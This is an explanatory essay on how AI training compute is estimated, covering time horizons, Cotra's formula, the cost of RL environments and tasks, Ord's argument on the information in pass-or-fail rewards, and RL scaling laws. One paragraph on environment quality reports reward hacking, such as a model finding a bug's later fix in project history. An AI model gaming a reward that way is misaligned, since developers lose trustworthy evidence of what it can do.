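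Time horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

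The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ranges from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a consistent error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Earlier in the year, *METR Time Horizons* had estimated growth at tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so the November trend shows no slowdown yet.

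METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's effective horizon length describes how long a model has to run during training before it gets useful feedback. METR's measure is in human working time, and Cotra's is in the model's subjective time. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens to complete a task that takes a person 27 hours. At five tokens per subjective second, its attempt lasts less than six subjective hours.

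The measured time horizons nevertheless show that H can be much shorter than the tasks a model learns to do. Training a trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. If every data point required a 100,000-token attempt instead of a single token, the same training would take 10^31 FLOP and cost $100 trillion at Cotra's 2020 price. No developer has spent close to that, so most of the feedback must have come far sooner. AI Futures Project guesses that models might get 90% of their training from predicting the next token, 9% from simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% from everything else. If the problems and essays take ten subjective minutes and everything else takes ten hours, H is about seven minutes.

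Training with short feedback loops can produce long time horizons, partly because long tasks consist of many short steps. If a model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps, it has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row. If better training cuts the failure rate to 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138, even though the training tasks haven't become longer. This is a simplification, since a good worker also notices and corrects mistakes, but it supports Cotra's suggestion that developers could build long tasks out of short ones.

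The evidence is strongest for work that a program can check. METR (2026) warns that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, so the time horizon on that work is probably only a few hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. RL is harder to apply to such work because success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

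METR's original tasks also don't test the ability that Cotra based her case for long horizons on. The tasks are self-contained and need no prior knowledge of a particular codebase, whereas a new employee spends weeks learning how an organisation works, much of it from colleagues. A model could reach a time horizon of a month on such tasks without being able to learn an unfamiliar job in a month.

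## What do practice environments and attempts cost?

A network that learns by trial and error needs an environment to act in, and someone has to build and run it. Most estimates of training compute count the network's operations and assume the environment costs almost nothing.

### When the environment is almost free

If E is the computation that the environment performs per subjective second, Cotra's formula should strictly read

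training FLOP = (F + E) × H × K × P^α.

Cotra leaves E out because she expects it to be small compared with F, the computation of the model. For a model that works only with text, code, images or sound, she is clearly right, since the environment is little more than a file. Board games need almost as little computation, because the computer only has to keep track of the pieces. The same is true of Atari games, which ran on processors that performed about a million steps a second.

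Cotra thinks that environments like these, which take little compute to run, are probably enough to train a transformative model, though she is not confident. If training needs a rich simulated world instead, she still expects the model to use most of the compute. As she understands it, running a video game takes about as much computation as running the network that plays it. Those networks are far from perfect, so developers could use much larger ones in the same games.

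OpenAI Five fits this argument. Running Dota 2 cost as much as choosing the actions, but in the same game a brain-sized model would perform nearly a million times as many operations per second as the five copies of OpenAI Five's network.

The assumption is much weaker for small models. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, Nuño Sempere estimates from the recommended hardware that Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. That is a twenty-thousandth of F for a brain-sized model, but five times the F of Cotra's model for learning new video games, which is 10^11. Including the game's computation would raise her $200 million estimate to about $1.2 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because Sempere uses the hardware's top speed, which the game may not need.

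Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* also treats simulation as a small expense, except in self-play and other training with several agents, where each opponent is another large network to run. Cotra expects the other agents to be copies of the model being trained, so the developer at least doesn't have to train them separately.

### Simulating the world in which intelligence evolved

The assumption that the environment takes no compute is hardest to defend for the evolution hypothesis, whose 10^41 FLOP cover only the nervous systems of animals. Sempere objects that calculating how an animal's neurons fire requires knowing what the animal sees and touches, so the simulation needs an environment too. He doesn't know how detailed it would have to be. It might be something like Minecraft, or a whole planet modelled as finely as meteorologists model the atmosphere. Misha Yagudin, who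 discussed the objection with him, pointed out that an environment that added 10% to the compute would hardly change the estimate, but one that multiplied it by 10^10 would make the estimate far too low.

One reply to Sempere started from a budget. Cotra's animals perform 10^25 FLOP/s between them, so another 4 × 10^24 for their surroundings would hardly change the total. The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10^14 square metres, which gives

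4 × 10^24 / (5 × 10^14) = 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s per square metre,

or 8 × 10^11 for every square of ten metres by ten. By Sempere's own figure, that is enough to run Minecraft separately on each of those squares, oceans included. The computer could also save effort by simulating empty places more coarsely.

The budget looks much tighter if the detail has to follow the animals. Dividing it among 10^21 nematode worms gives each worm 4,000 FLOP/s, less than Cotra allows for its nervous system. Giving each worm the computing power of a modest graphics processor, 10^11 FLOP/s, would raise the total from 10^41 to 10^48 FLOP. The commenter who proposed the budget doubts that worms need so much. Sempere also had doubts about the squares, since animals and objects move between them and a world simulated only in places still has to stay consistent.

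Other commenters questioned whether a physical world is necessary. A run on the scale of evolution might consist of fairly simple games played for an enormously long time, in which case the environment's share would be no larger than usual. Another suggestion was to use recorded data, which takes almost no compute to run. But a learner that acts needs to see the results of its own choices, and a recording shows only the results of someone else's. A recording that covered every possible choice would be impractically large.

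Nobody has shown how much detail the evolution of intelligence requires, so the amount of computation this world would need remains a guess. This uncertainty barely affects Cotra's forecast, in which the evolution hypothesis has a weight of 10%. It matters more to people who use 10^41 FLOP as a safe upper bound, because the bound holds only if that much computation would be enough. The budget's author conceded that the environment might add as much as six orders of magnitude, which could delay an affordable run by decades.

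### Waiting for an episode to end

Training also takes time, and more compute doesn't always shorten it. In RL, the network has to finish some episodes before the training program can improve it, and the improved network then needs new episodes. Running more copies of the network produces more episodes per round, but each round still takes as long as an episode.

Suppose training takes 1,000 rounds, with episodes that each last three subjective years. At human speed, it would take 3,000 years, however many copies ran in parallel. Cotra therefore expects that a long-horizon model would need to run thousands of forward passes a second. If each episode then takes five hours, the 1,000 rounds take about seven months.

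That speed requires a lot of hardware at once. By Liu's figures for the A100, one chip would need about 400 seconds to read the 3 × 10^14 parameters of a brain-sized model from its memory. Making 5,000 passes a second would therefore require spreading the parameters over about two million A100s, even if the chips could exchange results instantly. At $15,000 each, they would cost $30 billion. This hardware would not be wasted, because many copies of the model can share each reading of the parameters. But using a tenth as many chips would make every round take ten times as long.

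The environment has to keep up with the model, which simulated worlds can do up to a point. Fitting the 10^16 seconds of evolution into ten years would require running the world about 30 million times faster than real time. The commenter who drew up the budget for Sempere accepted that delays between computers could extend such a run to dozens of years.

A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked whether training a model to do month-long jobs requires an environment that lasts a month. For software, it usually doesn't, because a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 100,000 tokens in about half an hour, and most test programs finish in minutes. A clinical trial or a sales campaign, however, takes the same time whether a person or a model runs it. These delays are a serious obstacle mainly because networks need far more attempts to learn a job than people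 do. People learn most jobs in a few years despite the same delays.

### The price of one hard software task

Language models that write software now train in environments that a computer can copy and restart. The model makes many separate attempts at a task, such as fixing a bug, and a grading program checks each result. Three published guesses at what this costs per task range from $10 to tens of thousands of dollars.

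In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) guesses that a long attempt costs between $0.10 and $1 and that a developer makes 100 to 1,000 attempts for each task. Together, these guesses imply a cost of $10 to $1,000 per task.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, build up the price of an attempt from its length. They run Mechanize, a company that sells training environments. In their experience, an attempt at one of the most advanced tasks of the time took about 100,000 tokens, and lengths were growing fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 a year later. Customers paid $15 per million tokens for the output of Grok 4, a leading model from Elon Musk's company xAI. With 64 attempts in a group and five uses of each task in different training runs, the calculation is

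If an attempt at a task uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, it costs $7.50. At 64 attempts per training run, the task costs $480 per run, or $2,400 over its life if it is used in five runs.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post on the Redwood Research blog thought his number of attempts was 10 to 100 times too low. The commenter reasoned that a developer would want about 100 rounds of learning with about 100 attempts in each, or 10,000 in all.

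| Estimate | Cost per attempt | Attempts | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, low end | $0.10 | 100 | $10 |
| Greenblatt, high end | $1 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 100,000 tokens | $1.50 | 320 | $480 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 500,000 tokens | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| Commenter's attempts at Greenblatt's prices | $0.10 to $1 | 10,000 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Commenter's attempts at Mechanize's price | $7.50 | 10,000 | $75,000 |

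Greenblatt and Mechanize disagree almost entirely about the price of an attempt. Their numbers of attempts are close: the midpoint of Greenblatt's range, on a logarithmic scale, is 316, and Mechanize's figure is 320 (64 times five). His midpoint for the price is about $0.32, while Mechanize's figure is $7.50, about 24 times as much.

When a reader asked about this gap, Greenblatt replied that developers charge customers perhaps three times what the computation costs them, and that they train on many tasks much shorter than the hardest ones. At a third of Grok 4's price, or $5 per million tokens, his $0.10 to $1 buys 20,000 to 200,000 tokens. Erdil and colleagues give 20,000 tokens as the average length for SWE-bench Verified, an older collection of real software bugs. So the two estimates mostly describe tasks of different lengths, and Mechanize's fits the harder tasks better.

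Erdil and colleagues use the price customers pay for computation rather than the developer's own cost, because the developer could have sold the same computation. That is reasonable when demand exceeds the developer's supply of chips, but too high when the developer has chips to spare. Their total also leaves out the learning step and the machines that run the software under test, which lowers the estimate.

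The commenter's 10,000 attempts are harder to accept as a figure for one task. The developer would have to make 100 attempts at that task in each of 100 rounds, but a round usually includes several tasks. If a round of 100 attempts is split into groups of eight, with each group on one task, it covers about 12 tasks, and 100 such rounds would make up a small training run.

Hard tasks need more attempts than easy ones, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts, and a 73% chance in a group of 64. Developers whom Barber and Denain consulted for Epoch AI in early 2026 wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

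Whole collections of tasks are expensive at these prices. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 24,667 coding tasks for its V3.2 model. At Mechanize's $480 per task, one pass through that many tasks would cost about $12 million. That is far less than a brain-sized training run would cost, but the tasks take hours rather than years, and 25,000 of them, all in software, don't cover the range of work in the economy.

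### What developers pay for environments

People debated whether environments could hold back AGI well before there was much of a market for them. In a discussion of *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, one side argued that researchers' time in 2013 was better spent fixing the software that ran neural networks than adding more Atari games. The other replied that progress on existing games was the wrong test, because different environments might have brought AGI closer. Developers' spending since then suggests that they find good environments scarce. Scale AI, which supplies training data, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

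Barber and Denain found that one task usually costs $200 to $2,000 to make. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared rights. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that copies of websites, in which a model practises clicking and typing, cost about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as the office messaging service Slack costs around $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so with 300 tasks it would add $1,000 to the cost of each.

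Making a task can therefore cost nearly as much as all the attempts at it, for which Mechanize's figure is $2,400. Cotra's formula can't include this expense, because most of it is human labour rather than computation. Erdil and colleagues expected the price per task to reach a few thousand dollars by about August 2026. They argue that a developer would be foolish to waste $2,400 of attempts on a $100 task. However, they sell tasks, so they have an interest in this conclusion, and Greenblatt thought they overstated average spending at least tenfold. Prices in early 2026 were between the two views.

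Some tasks cost far less because a program can make them from existing work. Kourabi and Patel describe the SWE-rebench pipeline, which starts from 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to public software projects. It keeps a change only if at least one of the project's tests fails without it and every test that failed without it passes with it. About 21,000 tasks, or 5%, remain after this and the other filters. A second method makes tasks by inserting faults into working programs.

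Good environments are harder to buy in large numbers. The people Barber and Denain consulted worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug might find the fix that programmers later made in the project's history. Makers of environments often need many rounds of revision to close such loopholes. They also find it harder to manage experts and check their work than to find them. One researcher complained about the many useless copies of websites that people had hastily built with AI.

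Developers spend a lot on environments, but much less than they spend on compute. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. The comparison is rough because the companies differ in size and only part of that compute goes to RL. Greenblatt expects environments to cost about a tenth as much as RL compute. He reasons that developers can order more chips from an established industry but can't expand the production of good environments as quickly.

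By October 2026, Halluminate, a nine-person company that makes financial environments, had reached annualised revenue in the tens of millions of dollars, with four leading American developers as customers (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). One of its test tasks involves revising a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that environments must become about twice as complex every six to eight months to keep improving the best models, Inc. Russia reported. If the cost of making environments rose in proportion to their complexity, it would grow about three- to fourfold a year.

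AI could slow this growth by building the environments itself. In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that people need a few days to make a good new class of environment, and that a model would have to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time to make one mostly alone. He expected models to reach this level in about three years. METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November 2026 is for a 50% success rate, so the best public models were getting closer to his threshold but had probably not reached it.

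### Tasks that nobody can copy

Developers hope that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general ability to solve problems. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts at once in a simulator that always starts from the same state and responds in the same way. For example, a thousand copies of a model can each work on their own identical copy of a program.

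In computer use, a model operates ordinary websites and applications. Success is often easy to check, for example by seeing whether the goods were ordered. Yet models have improved much more slowly at this than at programming. Dwarkesh Patel partly attributes this to the difficulty of practising. A developer can't send a thousand agents through the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them, and building copies of websites takes a lot of work.

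He recognises that the example doesn't isolate the effect. Pretraining also includes less good visual data than good text, and video fills models' limited working memory faster than text does. He expects models to get much better at using computers once AI can build accurate copies of applications.

No one can copy a court case, an election or a new company. Suppose a developer wanted a model to learn to start businesses, and gave each of 64 attempts $1 million and a year. One group of attempts would cost $64 million before any spending on computation, and the training program could improve the model only once a year. Each business would also face different customers and might compete with the other 63, so the attempts would not be comparable and the developer could hardly tell which of the model's decisions had made the difference.

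Models would not need to train on such work if skills carried over well enough from tasks that a computer can repeat. Scale AI's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz that skills carry over to some extent but that there are "fundamental limitations". Dwarkesh Patel regards it as an open question. He would rather have models learn from the work they already do for customers, who pay for the attempts, with the real world serving as the practice environment at no extra cost. But each of those jobs happens only once, so a model would have to learn from one attempt what it now learns from hundreds.

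## What changes when reinforcement learning starts from a language model?

A language model can learn a software task from hundreds of attempts because pretraining has already taught it to read instructions and write working code. Cotra's formula, F × H × K × P^α, fits this kind of training badly. H is an average, so it can cover a mix of short and long data points, but the number of data points depends only on the size of the network, regardless of what the network has already learned.

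Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used RL to train a language model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems for 7,400 steps. Their standard set-up uses 768 attempts per step, which would make about 5.7 million attempts in total. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, Cotra's formula gives 140 billion data points for a network of that size, about 25,000 times as many. The RL run could be so short because the model had already been pretrained. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describing the other techniques of modern AI as mostly harnessing an intelligence that pretraining produces.

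An estimate for such a model needs a separate term for each stage:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D + 8 × N × E × L.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in pretraining. E is the number of attempts in RL and L the number of tokens the model generates in each. The factor of 8 includes both generating a token and training on it. Pretraining a trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens takes 10^26 FLOP. The same compute would be enough for 1.3 billion RL attempts of 10,000 tokens each, or 13 million attempts of a million tokens each.

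### How much a pass or a fail can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares how much information a model can gain from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, each token provides at most about 16 bits, or about 11 once the model has learned how common each token is. A well-trained model can partly predict the next token from the context, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

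He checked this against GPT-4. A network with 10^12 parameters can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, and OpenAI trained it on about 10^13 tokens, which comes to 3 bits of storage per token. The check is loose because it measures storage capacity, not what the network learned. Many networks work nearly as well with each parameter rounded to 8 bits, which would lower the result to less than 1 bit per token.

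In RL on tasks that a program can check, the model writes a whole attempt and then learns only whether it passed. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a surprising result is worth more than an expected one. If the model passes with probability p, the average information per attempt is

I(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)).

The slope of this curve is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is zero only at p = ½. The curve peaks there at I(p) = 1, so an attempt can yield at most 1 bit on average.

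| Success rate | Average information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 0% or 100% | none |

When a model succeeds at a task once in 100 attempts, the success provides 6.6 bits of information, but the 99 failures provide almost none. Ord points out that the same problem arises when a developer wants to raise a model's reliability above 99%. At that level, 12 attempts provide as much information as one attempt at a task of medium difficulty.

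The length of an attempt determines how thinly this bit is spread. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. Ord therefore takes 10,000 tokens as a typical attempt for early reasoning models. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses a million. The gap between the two kinds of training is then

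3 ÷ (1/10,000) = 30,000 for short attempts,
3 ÷ (1/1,000,000) = 3 million for long ones.

Ord rounds the range down to between 1,000 and 1,000,000. This ratio compares tokens, and a ratio of FLOP would be a third larger, because in RL the model has to generate the tokens as well as train on them.

Seventeen trillion tokens at 3 bits each contain about 5 × 10^13 bits. If a pass-or-fail reward provides one bit per attempt, a developer would need 5 × 10^13 attempts to provide the same amount of information. At 10,000 tokens per attempt and a trillion parameters, those attempts would take 4 × 10^30 FLOP, or 40,000 times the compute for pretraining. RL with this kind of reward therefore takes too much compute to replace pretraining as a source of general knowledge.

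### What the bits are worth

Ord gives several reasons to be careful with this argument. The argument sets a limit on what a model could learn from each token, and a model may learn much less than that in either kind of training. A developer can also give partial credit. If the reward is the number of tests a program passes out of 20, there are 21 possible results, which can carry up to 4.4 bits. But Ord doubts that a model could usefully extract more than a few bits from even a very finely graded score, so partial credit would reduce the gap, which is at least in the tens of thousands, by only a small factor.

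A more serious objection is that some bits are more useful than others. Many of the bits in pretraining record details such as the exact wording of a forum comment, while the result of a task is nearly always relevant to how to do the task. A model that already has many ways of approaching a problem may need very little information to settle on a good one, since twenty bits are enough to pick out one strategy from a million.

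AlphaGo Zero needed little feedback to surpass the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. The results of its 4.9 million games held at most about 600 kilobytes of information, and the rest of what it learned came from computation. The rules of Go already determine which moves are good, and the program's search worked out some of the consequences, which the network then learned to predict. A count of feedback bits does not include what a learner can work out for itself. Learning by computation helps most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each consequence, and least where only the outside world can supply the answer.

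Developers can also reuse successful attempts as training text. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel describes RL as a way of making synthetic data, in which a developer uses compute to search for attempts that pass a check and then trains the model to predict them. The model that wrote the attempts gains no outside information except which ones passed or failed, but a different model can learn from every token. The search has to happen only once, and later or smaller models can then learn from the results at a rate closer to that of pretraining. Patel thinks developers of open models stay within months of the leaders because they can collect such text through a leading model's public interface.

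Ord still expects the gap to matter, and suspects that its effect is a lack of breadth. DeepMind hoped that a network trained on one Atari game would learn the next one faster, but the earlier training usually hindered it. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that the developers of GPT-3 and GPT-4 never had in mind, so the models had abilities that surprised them. Ord predicts fewer such surprises as RL takes over, with large gains on the tasks developers choose and smaller ones elsewhere. Models have improved more slowly at operating a computer by sight than at programming, which fits his prediction, though developers have also found it harder to give models practice at computer use.

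### Ten thousand times the compute

Ord's second finding is about how much a reasoning model's results improve when a developer uses more compute for RL training. A developer can also improve results by letting the model write more tokens before it answers, which is called inference scaling. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the two methods using charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models.

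The main evidence is a pair of graphs from the launch of o1 in 2024, which plot accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with about 100 times as much inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with about 100 times as much RL compute. The slope for RL was roughly half as steep, so the same improvement took about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. On this basis, scaling up RL compute by a factor of 10,000 improves accuracy about as much as scaling up inference compute by a factor of 100, and a tenfold increase in RL compute is equivalent to about a threefold increase in inference compute.

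A chart from the launch of o3 in 2025 extends the RL curve. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased by four orders of magnitude. Ord also compared finished models and found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance. OpenAI had trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other tests, which would fit a further tenfold increase in RL compute, though OpenAI has not said there was one.

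The factor of 10,000 is a round number. If each 100-fold increase in RL compute adds 33 percentage points, a rise of 60 points takes about 4,000 times as much compute. The o3 chart gives about 7,000. Small differences in the slope read off a graph change the estimate a lot because the slope determines the exponent.

Ord also estimates how RL compares with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last, and earlier research suggests that matching such a step through inference takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching the step through RL takes a million times as much RL compute. Scaling up RL was still inexpensive at first, because developers had started with so little of it. If o1's RL cost 1% as much as its pretraining and o3's cost 10%, a tenfold increase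 in RL raised the total cost by only about 9%. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5.

Ord calculated that another improvement the size of a GPT generation, through RL alone, would require replacing each chip in xAI's 200,000-chip data centre with five data centres of the same size. In the October 2025 version of his essay, he expected cheap scaling to end after one more tenfold increase. By November, he allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

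Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well, and that adding inference often helps more than adding RL. It disputes Ord's figure of 10,000 because he had to read slopes off a few points on charts with unnumbered axes. Ord had found a version of the o1 chart with relative numbers, which partly addresses this criticism, but the data still come from one company and mostly from one mathematics test.

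Better methods could also change the slope. Epoch AI notes that in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method improved more than twice as fast with compute as a common older one. Those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, but Ord's RL slope was only half the inference slope, so doubling it would make the two equal. OpenAI also had little reason to cut the cost of RL when it was such a small part of the total.

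Epoch AI's other reply is that the cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls quickly. To solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. The cost fell by a factor of about three over those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Some of this decline may be specific to benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

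Shorter answers also reduce the compute RL needs. If a model solves the same problem in an eighth of the tokens, each attempt uses an eighth of the compute and yields the same one bit of feedback.

### How far RL curves can be extended

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours finding out whether a short RL run can predict a long one. They describe the pass rate R on unseen problems as an S-shaped function of RL compute C,

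R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R₀ is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute. That is a factor of 81 if B = 1 and about 6,600 if B = 0.5.

To test the curve, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with the 8-billion-parameter model and predicted the next 50,000. The results closely followed the prediction. They also found that methods have different ceilings, so a method that is ahead early can end up with the lower score. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while changes such as the order of the problems mostly affected how quickly the model approached it.

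The ceiling is the main difference from the pretraining scaling laws that Cotra and Dewey used. For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, extra RL compute cannot take the model past it. A developer has to change something else, such as the size of the model, which has a large effect. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that a larger model in the same experiments overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute.

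Few runs last long enough to show where the ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale and finds that both fit the measured range almost perfectly. In mathematics, their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. An estimate for AGI has to extend one of these fits by several orders of magnitude, over which the line keeps rising and the S-shaped curve levels off.

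### Dividing a budget between the two stages

Developers also need to know how much to pretrain before they switch to RL. Testing this on large language models would be far too expensive, so in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess. They pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. They then trained the networks on worked examples in which a model lists possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they applied RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move of the solution was correct and 0 otherwise.

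Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the results followed

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref).

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL is the RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference level. A lower loss therefore means a better score at any amount of RL compute, and more pretraining data means a larger gain, g, from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Networks that switched to RL too early gained little from it.

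The best share of compute for RL grew with the total compute budget. For the network with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32%. The fitted law also gives the best network size for each budget. RL's share was about 20% where that size was 50 million parameters and 28% where it was 680 million. The best amount of pretraining data stayed close to the amount given by the Chinchilla rule.

A simplified version of the problem shows where such shares come from. Suppose that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds u points to a model's score, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds v points. The budget is best divided when one more FLOP adds the same amount in either stage, which requires u / C_pre = v / C_RL. RL's share of the total is then

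v / (u + v).

In Ord's estimate, increasing pretraining by a factor of 100 gains as much as increasing RL by a factor of a million. If u and v are the gains from a tenfold increase in pretraining and RL, then 2u = 6v, so v is a third of u. The best share for RL is then 25% of the budget, even though RL scales so poorly. This is within the range that Shen and colleagues found in chess, though the two estimates share only this simple mathematical form. If a developer starts with equal spending on both stages, multiplying only RL by ten raises the total cost 5.5 times and gains u/3, while multiplying both stages by 5.5 costs the same and gains almost three times as much.

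The chess experiments used up to about 10^21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of a large modern run. Shen and colleagues present their law as a local trend that breaks down when a model nears the top of the scale. They found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model that they pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Sasha Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss also led to better results after RL in a commercial coding model.

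The chess experiment also bears on the claim that RL only sharpens what a model already knows. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the network already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the network's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. RL clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first try. In the larger networks, it hardly changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 tries, whereas more pretraining raised that chance.

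### RL's share of training compute

When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. RL's share has since grown quickly, but leading developers rarely publish it.

| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | about 1% | Ord's illustration |
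| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 3.75% | chip-hours, from Khatri and colleagues |
| o3 (2025) | about 10% | Ord's illustration |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 100% | Ord's reading of a chart by xAI |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | over 100% | Cursor's statement, for all training after pretraining |

The figure for 2026 comes from *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) by Cursor, which makes programming tools. Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model as the previous version. Composer 1.5 is a specialised coding model, so it is weak evidence about the largest general models. In late 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to equal spending but had not quite reached it.

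Equal spending is optimal in the simple model only if v = u, which would make the returns to RL three times as high as Ord's estimate. Developers may have found such returns. They may also be using RL to train skills that models can't learn from any amount of text, or spreading the cost of one pretrained model over several rounds of RL, as Cursor did.

OpenAI's models show how much RL can add to the same base model. Kourabi and Patel report that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from later training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), noting that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, says that GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, o1 142.5 and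 o3 149, with almost the same pretraining loss. GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI scaled up pretraining instead, had a clearly lower loss but scored only 137.

By these figures, RL was better value for money in 2024 and 2025. Part of the gain came from the longer reasoning that RL made possible, which users pay for each time they run the model. RL training was also still small in scale, so a tenfold increase cost very little.

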